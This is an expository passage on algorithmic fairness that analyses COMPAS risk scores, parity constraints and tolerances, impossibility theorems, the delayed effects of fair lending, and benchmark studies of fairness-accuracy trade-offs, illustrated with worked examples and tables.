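Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss of public safety using ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida. They studied 3,377 Black and white defendants who had received a score from the risk tool COMPAS within 30 days of arrest. They counted defendants as dangerous if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. The others had spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest.

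The researchers trained their own risk model, without race as an input, because COMPAS gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and its developers didn't build it for this county. The new model ranked a randomly chosen violent reoffender above a randomly chosen other defendant 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race didn't improve the new model.

They then looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. They did this with no constraint and under three exact parity constraints, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

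| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The demographic parity rule would detain about 1,013 people if it were applied to all 3,377 defendants. About 172 of them would be released under a single threshold, and the parity rule would instead release the same number of higher-risk people. The increases in violent crime are relative to the crime that released defendants would commit under a single threshold, so a 9% increase doesn't mean that an additional 9% of defendants reoffend.

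But the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who didn't go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates are for exact parity, and a tolerance would lower them. A lottery between two rules that each detain 30% of defendants also detains 30%, so the frontier is convex here too. The single threshold leaves a 22-point gap in detention rates. With a 5-point tolerance, the increase in violent crime should therefore be at most 17/22 of 9%, or about 7%. For false positive rates, where the gap is 18 points, the increase should be at most about 5%. The actual increases could be much smaller, but the study didn't measure them.

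### When one threshold isn't one standard

A single threshold treats people alike only if the risk estimates are equally informative about both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how a designer could exploit this. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose score is above 30%. The designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives all of them a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and everyone faces the same threshold, but the court detains only Black defendants.

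The researchers compare this to redlining, in which lenders judged applicants by neighborhood and so refused creditworthy people who lived in poor areas. They know of no evidence that anyone has deliberately designed a risk score this way, though carelessness could have a similar effect. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the disparity but not its cause, because an honestly designed score could produce the same rates if white defendants' records contained nothing useful.

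Reliance on arrest records also weakens the argument. If police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily, they will arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same crimes, and a model trained on arrests will underestimate the risk of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime, because other research found the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses matched victims' reports. Their argument is therefore weaker for minor offenses, where police have more influence over who appears in the data.

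They also concede that their measure of benefit ignores long-term effects, and they don't claim that a single threshold is always best. A court could reduce the harm of its errors without group thresholds by collecting better data, detaining fewer people overall or replacing jail with community supervision. They accept that it may make sense for a university that wants a diverse class to depart from a single threshold, because the university is choosing a group and not only a set of individuals.

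### The right to be treated as an individual

Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that courts and police shouldn't use algorithmic predictions to justify punishment or policing decisions, a practice that both sides of this dispute accept. She argues that tools such as COMPAS violate a person's right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate doesn't fix this. Under her theory of punishment, negative retributivism, the state may punish people only as far as they deserve it for what they have done, so a prediction about future crimes can't justify punishment.

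This argument counts against parity constraints, because equalizing error rates across groups doesn't help a defendant who objects to the prediction itself. But it counts equally against the single threshold that Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe, which also detains people because of how others with similar records behaved. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer that threshold to parity constraints.

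This argument is also hard to extend to lending, because a loan isn't a punishment and a lender has to form some expectation about repayment. Sabera herself would allow algorithms in crime policy if they identify the causes of crime instead of predicting what individuals will do.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal treatment of each class

A different objection is that parity constraints have no single quantity to equalize. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica objected that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Defenders answered that the tool's scores were calibrated. Among defendants with a score of 7, for example, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

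Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can rarely satisfy both sides. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions resemble equalized odds but apply to average scores instead of decisions. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

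The reason is simple algebra. Let $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ be the groups' base rates, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the average scores of people with positive and negative labels, which the conditions require to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$\pi_a = \pi_a s_1 + (1-\pi_a)s_0, \qquad \pi_b = \pi_b s_1 + (1-\pi_b)s_0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

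$$\pi_a - \pi_b = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(s_1 - s_0).$$

If the base rates differ, $s_1 - s_0$ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with a positive label must score 1 and everyone else 0.

The earlier example with 200 applicants shows the size of the conflict. If the lender uses each applicant's true chance of repaying as the score, the score is calibrated. But the people who would repay have an average score of 0.74 in group A and 0.64 in group B, while those who would default average 0.39 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

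### Approximate versions of the conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict. Their bound uses a fixed continuous function $f$, with $f(x)$ approaching zero as $x$ does. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, if a score meets all three conditions to within $\varepsilon$, then either the base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or people with positive labels have an average score of at least $1 - f(\varepsilon)$ in each group. The data must therefore be close to one of the two exceptions. How close depends on $f$, so this statement alone doesn't determine what a 5-point tolerance allows.

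*The Pokémon Theorem* gives explicit inequalities. Let a group's calibration error, $\zeta$, be its base rate minus its average score. Let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the differences between the groups' average scores among people with positive and negative labels. For a score $S$ with group averages $\bar S_a$ and $\bar S_b$,

$$|\pi_a-\pi_b| \le |\bar S_a-\bar S_b| + |\zeta_a-\zeta_b|,$$

$$|\pi_a-\pi_b|\;E\big[|S-Y| \,\big|\, A=a\big] \le |\zeta_a-\zeta_b| + \pi_b|d_1| + (1-\pi_b)|d_0|.$$

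The second inequality also holds with the groups swapped. Its left-hand side contains the average error, the average distance between a person's score and their label of 0 or 1.

Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the groups' calibration errors differ by 0.05. The first inequality then requires the average scores to differ by at least $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$, as 0.475 and 0.325 do, for example. Nearly calibrated scores therefore can't have nearly the same average in both groups. A lender could still approve both groups at the same rate by using a different threshold for each group, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues would object to that.

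If the base rates stay the same, but the calibration errors differ by 0.02 and both class averages differ by 0.05, the right-hand side of the second inequality is 0.07. The average error can then be at most $0.07/0.20 = 0.35$ in each group. This limit rules out a score that gives everyone their group's base rate, because its average error would be 0.5 in one group and 0.42 in the other. A perfect score would have an error of zero, which leaves plenty of room below 0.35 for a useful but imperfect predictor.

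The limit on average error is proportional to the slack. With a slack of 0.02 instead of 0.07, the average error could be at most 0.10, which few real predictors of repayment or reoffending would achieve. But if the base rates differed by only 5 points, a slack of 0.07 would impose no limit.

There is a similar inequality for a lender that wants demographic parity and equalized odds together. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in selection rates and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group,

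$$|TPR - FPR| \le \frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|\pi_a-\pi_b|},$$

where $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true and false positive rates. If both are zero, the lender approves good and bad applicants equally often, so its decisions are useless. With base rates of 50% and 30% and two 5-point tolerances, the difference can be as large as 0.5, for example if the lender approves 70% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

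*The Pokémon Theorem* also tests three real data sets, where the conflict varies with the gap in base rates. That gap is 19.9 points between men and women in the Adult income data, 13.2 points between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, and 8.6 points between white and non-white people in California income data. Two 5-point tolerances would limit the difference between true and false positive rates to about 0.50 in the Adult data and 0.76 in the COMPAS data, but would impose no limit in the California data.

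### Models that meet several criteria within small margins

These inequalities are necessary but not sufficient for a score to exist. Even when all of them hold, the applicants' features may not predict repayment well enough to produce the score.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) look for models that nearly satisfy several fairness criteria. They point out that practitioners rarely insist on exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They find many models that come close to simultaneously equalizing false negative rates, false positive rates and the share of approved applicants who repay, even when base rates differ moderately.

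The arithmetic is easy to check with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| Rates | Group 1 (50% repay) | Group 2 (30% repay) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact equalized odds** | | | |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Approved applicants who repay | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| **Relaxed** | | | |
| True positive rate | 68% | 72% | 4 points |
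| False positive rate | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| Approved applicants who repay | 84.0% | 79.4% | 4.5 points |

Small differences in error rates remove most of the gap in repayment, so this imperfect classifier meets all three criteria within 5 points. With these base rates, a classifier that approves some applicants who would repay can meet all three exactly only if it approves no one who would default.

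Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for overall accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. Given the two base rates and the tolerance on each measure, it gives the possible combinations of rates, which they call the fairness region. A practitioner can use it to check before training whether the goal is impossible. However, a lender's data may not be good enough to reach a combination that the base rates allow. The experiments are therefore more important than the formula, and Bell and colleagues report finding models within the region on five real data sets. They also find that more models can become feasible when there are fewer loans or interview places to give out.

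Bell and colleagues' result is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero, while Bell and colleagues use tolerances that are often a sizable fraction of the difference in base rates. The conflict between fairness criteria is as serious as ever for someone who thinks only exact equality is fair. If some tolerance is acceptable, the severity of the conflict depends on how large the tolerance is compared with the difference in base rates. A 5-point tolerance with a 20-point difference leaves considerable room to satisfy the criteria together.

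*The Pokémon Theorem* takes its name from a broader result, that no finite list of criteria can certify that two groups' data are alike. Suppose a lender finds that the groups have equal averages on every measurement in a finite list. If the groups' features still differ in any way, their averages will differ on some other measurement. Allowing a tolerance on each measurement doesn't help if the overall difference between the groups is large enough. This is a good reason not to call a model fair because it passed a checklist, but a weaker reason to drop parity constraints, since many of the remaining differences may have nothing to do with the decision.

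### Parity can hurt the group with fewer loans

More loans don't always help a group, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record than before. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* models this by assuming that each repayment raises the borrower's credit score by a fixed amount and earns the bank a fixed profit, while each default lowers the score by a fixed amount and causes the bank a fixed loss.

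In the paper's simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on people whose chance is above 80%. Lending to people between two-thirds and 80% would cost the bank money but help the borrowers. If the bank also lends to people below two-thirds, each additional loan lowers the group's expected average score, and eventually the average falls below where it started.

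The paper proves that a profit-maximizing bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also helps the borrower on average. Demographic parity can lower that average. The danger is greatest when the group with fewer loans is a small part of the population, because the bank then loses less by approving many more people in that group than by refusing people in the larger one. Equal opportunity can also lower a group's average score. It can even make the bank approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, if that group already had the higher true positive rate.

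The simulation used the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied, with Black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. With the four-to-one ratio of loss to profit, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and profit maximization didn't. With a ten-to-one ratio, none of the three policies lowered it. A bank with that ratio lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it can approve many more Black borrowers before the loans start to lower the group's average score.

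The same score changes can be applied to the 100 applicants in group B of the earlier example.

| Rule | People approved in B | Average score change in B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | +10.5 points |
| 10-point tolerance | 30 | +4.5 points |
| Exact parity, by refusing more people in A | 30 | +4.5 points |
| Exact parity, by approving more people in B | 40 | −8.25 points |

The tolerance avoids the worst outcome, but B would still do better with no constraint. Each of the 10 borderline people has only a 40% chance of repaying and loses 60 points on average by getting a loan. The two versions of exact parity are equally accurate, so a lender that looked only at accuracy and the gap would have no reason to prefer the harmless one.

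### Between no constraint and parity

A lender that raises a penalty on the gap in selection rates moves through the same policies as one that tightens a limit on it. Suppose the lender subtracts $\lambda$ times the absolute gap from its average profit per applicant, and group $b$ has the lower selection rate. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the groups' shares of applicants. As long as a gap remains, the lender approves people in $b$ until the expected loss on the next loan reaches $\lambda/p_b$, and people in $a$ until the expected profit falls to $\lambda/p_a$. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* shows that as $\lambda$ rises, the gap never widens and the selection rate in $b$ never falls. With this penalty, the lender reaches exact parity at a finite value of $\lambda$.

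In the example with 200 applicants, if we replace profit with accuracy, a $\lambda$ below 0.1 changes nothing. Any value between 0.1 and 0.4 leaves a 10-point gap, and any value above 0.4 gives exact parity. The values 0.1 and 0.4 also appeared earlier as the Lagrange multipliers for a tolerance.

For the simulated bank with the four-to-one ratio, if a repaid loan earns a profit of 1, a loan to a borrower whose chance of repaying is $\eta$ has an expected profit of $5\eta - 4$. At $\lambda = 0.09$, the bank approves Black borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 70% and white borrowers whose chance is above about 82%. At $\lambda = 0.12$, the threshold for Black borrowers reaches two-thirds, where another loan no longer raises the expected score, and a larger penalty makes the group worse off. Exact demographic parity lowered the average score in this simulation, so Black borrowers did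 best with a gap in approval rates that was smaller than the unconstrained gap but above zero. This is a reason to prefer a well-chosen tolerance to exact demographic parity.

The harm also depends on assumptions that may not hold:

- The model assumes that the bank measures creditworthiness correctly. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group, it lends to too few of them, and a parity constraint helps in more cases.
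- Being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score in the model. If refusal does lasting damage, extra loans are worth more than the model implies.
- The model follows one round of lending and looks only at a group's average. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that favoring minority borrowers could eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth, which one round can't capture.
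- The researchers chose the gains and losses in credit score, and the result changes with the bank's ratio of loss to profit.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* also proposes an alternative that doesn't compare the groups. The bank decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then chooses the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that budget. The tolerance applies to lost profit instead of the gap between groups, but the bank needs a reliable estimate of how a loan will affect each borrower.

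## How much accuracy a tolerance saves in practice

A tolerance can save at most the accuracy lost under exact parity. Because the accuracy–fairness frontier is convex, it saves at least a proportional share of that loss, so a 5-point tolerance on a 20-point gap saves between a quarter of the loss and all of it. These limits apply to the best possible classifiers, which trained models only approximate. Even so, the accuracy lost in an experiment with nearly exact parity is a rough upper limit on what a tolerance could have saved.

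### The 2018 reductions experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four data sets that researchers still use today.

| Data | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Earns more than \$50,000 | Men and women |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffends | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passes the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Has a prestigious occupation | Men and women |

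They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on three-quarters of each data set, under demographic parity and under equalized odds, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. These tolerances limit how far each group can deviate from the overall rate, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows two groups to differ by up to 20 percentage points. Another run on the income data used four groups defined by gender and race.

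On the remaining quarter of the data, the error rate varied much less than the gap did. Almost every method Agarwal and colleagues tried could remove most or all of the disparity with little effect on accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census, where error rose the most in relative terms. They don't explain why, but one possible reason, following Menon and Williamson, is that the features that predict a prestigious occupation in those data also predict gender.

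When the frontier between accuracy and fairness is this flat, allowing a tolerance saves little accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence for the reductions method than for relaxing parity.

The experiments also compared the reduction with older methods. Reweighting the training data gave accurate classifiers but often left substantial gaps, and relabeling borderline examples often produced more errors than necessary. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained model's thresholds for each group, removed the gap but sometimes made more errors than the reduction did when the two methods' gaps were statistically indistinguishable. Later researchers have disputed this comparison with post-processing.

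### Comparing methods at the same tolerance

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because researchers usually ran it at exact parity while allowing other methods a parity gap, and because the methods being compared often started from models of different quality.

To fix the first problem, they worked out how to post-process a model for equalized odds within a tolerance. Let group $s$ contain $N_s$ people with negative labels and $P_s$ with positive ones. The lender picks a false positive rate $F_s$ and a true positive rate $T_s$ for each group, from the region that the group's ROC curve makes attainable, to minimize

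$$\sum_s \big[N_s F_s + P_s(1-T_s)\big]$$

subject to $|F_s - F_{s'}| \le \varepsilon$ and $|T_s - T_{s'}| \le \varepsilon$ for every pair of groups. The total and the limits are all linear, so a standard linear programming solver finds the answer quickly.

The table shows the solution for the earlier example with 200 applicants. Each pair gives the false positive rate, then the true positive rate.

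| Tolerance | Group A | Group B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact parity) | 10%, 60% | 10%, 60% | 46.7 |
| 5 points | 10%, 60% | 5%, 65% | 41.7 |
| 10 points | 13%, 63% | 3%, 62% | 40.4 |
| No constraint | 40%, 90% | 3%, 62% | 35.0 |

Exact parity adds 11.7 errors. A 5-point tolerance removes 5 of them, and the next 5 points remove only 1.3 more. The first few points help most because exact equalized odds makes the lender decide about group B less accurately than its score allows, and a small tolerance almost eliminates that loss of accuracy. With a small tolerance, 65% of creditworthy people in B also get a loan, compared with 60% under exact parity and 62% with no constraint. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 removes the need for randomized decisions.

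"Unprocessing" fixes the second problem by keeping the scores of a model trained under a fairness constraint and setting each group's threshold to maximize accuracy without the constraint. The result shows how accurate predictions from those scores can be, so models trained under different constraints can be compared.

The experiment covered six data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million people each, five from a US census survey and one from a survey of medical spending. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, combining four kinds of model with five fairness methods, including both of the reductions. In each of 11 evaluations, they chose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness, and post-processed it at tolerances 0.01 apart. That model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of sampling error.

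Training under a constraint sometimes helped, since in three of the five census tasks the best scores came from a model that used a fairness method. But adjusting the thresholds of that one model then gave the whole accuracy-fairness frontier. The exponentiated-gradient reduction also took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

The study also shows that the same tolerance requires a larger reduction in the gap when there are more groups. On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 0.38 across four racial groups but only 0.16 between Black and white people. Meeting a tolerance of 0.05 therefore means removing about 87% of the gap with four groups and 69% with two.

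### When group thresholds aren't an option

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, so the result doesn't apply if the law forbids this or the lender doesn't have the information. The reductions need the protected attribute only during training, which Agarwal and colleagues count as a main advantage. However, to make the comparison fair, they gave it to every method as an input in their experiments, so their results don't show how much accuracy their method loses without it.

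*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) treats group-aware and group-blind classification separately and describes the difference between them as the cost of group-blindness. Chen and colleagues showed with their bias scores that a lender unsure of people's groups must reverse more decisions to close the same gap. A tolerance should therefore save more accuracy for a group-blind lender than for one that can use group thresholds.

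Post-processing also depends on good scores. Earlier proofs showed that group thresholds are the most accurate rule, and *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) extends them to a broader setting, but it still assumes that the lender knows everyone's true probability. Cruz and Hardt think boosted trees' scores are close enough to the true probabilities on tabular survey data, but they didn't test images or text. They also point out that other researchers have built counterexamples where post-processing isn't the best method.

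*Where to Intervene?* (2026) extends their finding to models trained on synthetic data generated under differential privacy. Post-processing again gave better trade-offs than changing the data or the training, at least for gaps in selection rates and true positive rates.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm that parity often causes only a small loss of accuracy, but they also show why an average loss can mislead. The largest, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), collected 44 data sets and formed 136 combinations of data and protected attributes. It applied seven fairness methods and an unconstrained baseline to each combination five times, which gave 5,440 models. Many of the changes in performance and fairness from the baseline were no larger than 0.01, but a sizable share of the rest showed the familiar trade-off between the two.

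Those tiny changes are weak evidence that parity requires little loss of accuracy. Simson and colleagues interpret them as cases in which the fairness methods were ineffective, and a method that doesn't change the gap can be expected to leave accuracy unchanged too. A small loss of accuracy is informative only alongside how much the method narrowed the gap. Simson and colleagues also found that no method was consistently the best. How well the other features predicted group membership helped predict the results of every method, which fits Menon and Williamson's account of when parity substantially reduces accuracy.

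In a COMPAS experiment, the method in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reduced a gap in error rates from 24.2 to 13.0 percentage points while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. On these data, the choice of method affected accuracy far more than narrowing the gap did, since two of the competing methods lowered accuracy to about 60% and still left gaps of about 20 points.

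*FAIRPLAI* (2025) found that, on five data sets, unconstrained models and models trained in Fairlearn differed in accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found a trade-off on all four of its data sets, and the size of the trade-off depended on how far the unconstrained model was from the target. The results were erratic on German Credit, which has only 1,000 people. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) varied the tolerance itself, which in that study limits the weights on the training examples rather than the gap of the finished classifier. Tightening it greatly reduced the gap in true positive rates on the Adult and German data, with a moderate loss of accuracy, but reduced the gap less on COMPAS. The exponentiated-gradient reduction reached smaller gaps but sometimes lost more accuracy.

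*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's group thresholds in eight evaluations and found much larger losses. The table shows three models trained on the same law school data under demographic parity.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 point | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
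| Gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |

Most of the 15-point loss in accuracy may not come from parity, since the random forest closed the same gap and lost only 1 point. A tolerance may therefore be less valuable here than the loss suggests. The constrained models also had a different goal. Narla set their thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, while the unconstrained models used the standard threshold. Changing the goal can alter predictions drastically by itself. On consumer loans with a 20% default rate, the share of borrowers whom one model predicted would default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would take an unconstrained model with the same goal, which the study didn't include.

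The study is more useful for models that were already close to parity. Four models started with gaps below 5 points, and imposing demographic parity widened the gap in three of them. For farm loans, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A lender with a 5-point tolerance would have left all four models unchanged.

### Programs with few places

Earlier evidence from public programs suggests that even exact parity can be nearly free. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programs that can help only a limited number of people or places:

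- A Kansas county has mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose inspects apartment buildings for serious safety violations but can't visit all 4,500 properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wants to support the 10,000 students in one state who are most likely to drop out.
- A school crowdfunding site could offer advice to 1,000 projects that might not reach their funding goal. The researchers devised this program themselves, using public data.

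In each case, they measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected who turned out to need help. For fairness they used recall, or the true positive rate. With the unadjusted models, recall in the Kansas program was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students reached 250%.

Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own threshold, chosen to equalize recall while keeping the number of places fixed. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Disparities fell substantially, and precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four programs, which is fewer than 5 people out of 500, or fewer than 100 students out of 10,000. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. These thresholds aimed for exact equal opportunity, so a tolerance could have saved at most a fraction of a point.

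A fixed number of places helps explain why. A program that adds someone from one group must drop someone from another, so each swap loses only the difference between their chances of needing help. Replacing a person at 52% with one at 48% loses 0.04 correct selections on average. A lender with no fixed number of loans may have to refuse someone with a 90% chance of repaying without approving anyone else instead.

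Rodolfa and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two further reasons why the trade-offs were small. When places are scarce, the threshold is high and many people on both sides of it need help, so a small shift in the threshold changes recall a lot. The models may also have predicted about equally well for every group. The researchers expect larger trade-offs where a program can serve more people or where the features are much less predictive for one group.

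The Broward County study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues is consistent with that expectation. It also fixed the number of people selected, but at 30% of defendants, compared with about 3% of students in the Salvadoran program. Equalizing false positive rates in Broward County increased violent crime by an estimated 7%. The two studies used different fairness criteria and measured the effects of parity differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

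### Is the trade-off a myth?

In a draft titled *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that fairness and accuracy do not generally trade off. One of his arguments is that criteria such as equalized odds already include accuracy, so meeting them can't reduce it. This is mistaken because equalized odds only requires error rates to be equal across groups, even if they are high, and meeting it can add errors, as in the example with 200 applicants.

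His main argument is stronger. Accuracy is measured against a recorded outcome, such as a manager's rating. If that record is biased against a group, a model that loses measured accuracy may actually be more accurate.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, mentions that researchers have made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. An existing model may therefore be far from the best frontier, but this doesn't show that the frontier is flat, and a lender with better data may still have to give up accuracy to reach parity. Some apparent gains may have simpler causes. Cruz and Hardt saw a few fairness methods beat unconstrained models on test accuracy, and they suggest that the methods' extra computation could be one reason.

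### When a constraint recovers the better classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a parity constraint can correct for biased records. Suppose a lender has 800 past applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and the labels are loan officers' judgments of who is creditworthy. The best rule approves half of each group, and in each group it is correct for 80% of the people it approves and 80% of those it rejects. The officers judged group A correctly but marked half of the creditworthy people in group B as bad risks.

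Among the 100 people in B whom the best rule would approve, 80 are creditworthy, but only 40 are recorded as such. A learner fitted to the records therefore refuses everyone in B. Under exact equal opportunity, it can't do this without also refusing everyone in A, which would add far more errors than it removed, so it returns to the best rule.

| Constraint | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
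|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 260 |
| Equal opportunity, 5-point tolerance | 229 | 204 |
| Exact equal opportunity | 230 | 200 |

Against the records, the constraint appears to lower accuracy from 79% to 77%. In truth, it raises accuracy from 74% to 80%.

With a 5-point tolerance, the learner here refuses about 6 more people in B because, according to the records, this will reduce errors. The extra refusals remove one recorded error but add four real ones. When the labels understate one group's merits, a tolerance saves accuracy only as measured against those labels.

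The theorem covers a broader kind of bias. Let $w$ be group B's share of the population and $e$ the error rate of the best rule. The records keep each truly positive example from B with probability $\beta_+$ and each negative one with probability $\beta_-$, and they mislabel a surviving positive with probability $\nu$. Exact equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

$$(1-w)(1-2e) + w\big[(1-e)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - e\beta_-\big] > 0,$$

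$$(1-w)(1-2e) + w\big[(1-e)\beta_- - e\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big] > 0.$$

The first condition means that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone would, and the second means that it makes fewer than approving everyone would. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is.

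Equalized odds can correct for missing examples but not for wrong labels. In the lending example, the best rule has a false positive rate of 20% in A but appears to have one of 40% in B, so requiring equalized odds on the recorded labels would rule it out. Demographic parity can fail when examples are missing. If the records omit half of B's positive examples, the best rule appears to select a smaller share of B than it does.

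The theorem's assumptions are strong. The two groups must have equal base rates, the best rule must be equally accurate for both, and the bias must affect creditworthy people in B at random. Together, these assumptions guarantee that the best rule already satisfies equal opportunity. If the groups really differ, as in the example with 200 applicants, the best rule may violate the constraint, in which case training under that constraint cannot recover it.

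In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) relax some of these assumptions. They let the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit, and show that the two inequalities are both necessary and sufficient when the error rate is uniform. They also extend the result to any distribution, if the classifier may decline to decide a small share of cases, and to any family of models whose most accurate member is fair and robust. The best model must therefore still be fair to begin with.

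Sharma and Deshpande add that random mislabeling doesn't change any group's true positive rate, so a classifier that meets a tolerance on the biased records also meets it on the true labels. This is correct in the lending example. But the learner still selects the wrong classifier among those that meet the tolerance, because it measures their accuracy on the biased records.

Evidence from real data is limited, because few data sets contain both a biased and an unbiased label for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024) used one that does, on school performance, and trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. Greater fairness lowered accuracy on the biased labels but raised it on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This result comes from a single data set, but it matches the theory. *Underrepresentation,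 Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deliberately corrupted training data and found that wrong labels lowered the disadvantaged group's true positive rate much more than a shortage of examples did. This suggests looking for label bias first.

The trade-off is therefore real for a given set of labels, but whether it matters depends on how well those labels measure what the designer wants to predict. Repayment records are fairly close to what a lender wants to know, although they exist only for people who got a loan. Arrest records and managers' ratings are less reliable measures of crime and job performance, and a designer should find out how unreliable they are before treating lost accuracy as a drawback.

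### Where a tolerance is worth having

When labels are reliable, a tolerance saves the most accuracy where exact parity would force the lender to reverse confident decisions. This happens under demographic parity when the groups' base rates are far apart, and under equalized odds when the score is much less informative about one group. Lenders that can't use group membership are also likely to benefit from a tolerance.

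A tolerance saves little accuracy when the model is already near parity, when a program can reach only a small share of those who need it, or when the score is about equally good for every group. In the California income predictions of Wang and colleagues, for example, the model was already near parity, and a tolerance saved very little accuracy.

A lender can't tell from published averages which case it is in, and some experiments, such as the COMPAS comparison by Barthakur and Chamon, don't measure how much accuracy a tolerance saves. A lender that is allowed to use group thresholds can find out by training one accurate model, post-processing it at a series of tolerances, and plotting the error at each tolerance on data it didn't use for training. If the curve is nearly flat down to zero tolerance, the lender has no accuracy-based reason to stop short of parity.

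## Whether a tolerance met in training holds for new people

A constraint in training limits the gap between groups in the training records, but a lender wants to limit the gap among future applicants. That gap can be larger because the records are only a sample, some of them may list the wrong group, and the applicants may change after the lender starts using the model.

### Sampling error and the smallest group

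Suppose a lender measures a selection rate $p$ on $n$ people it didn't use for training. The 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate near one half, a sample of 400 people gives a margin of error of about 5 points, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400 people. The gap between two groups is the difference between two measured rates, so its margin is larger than that of either rate.

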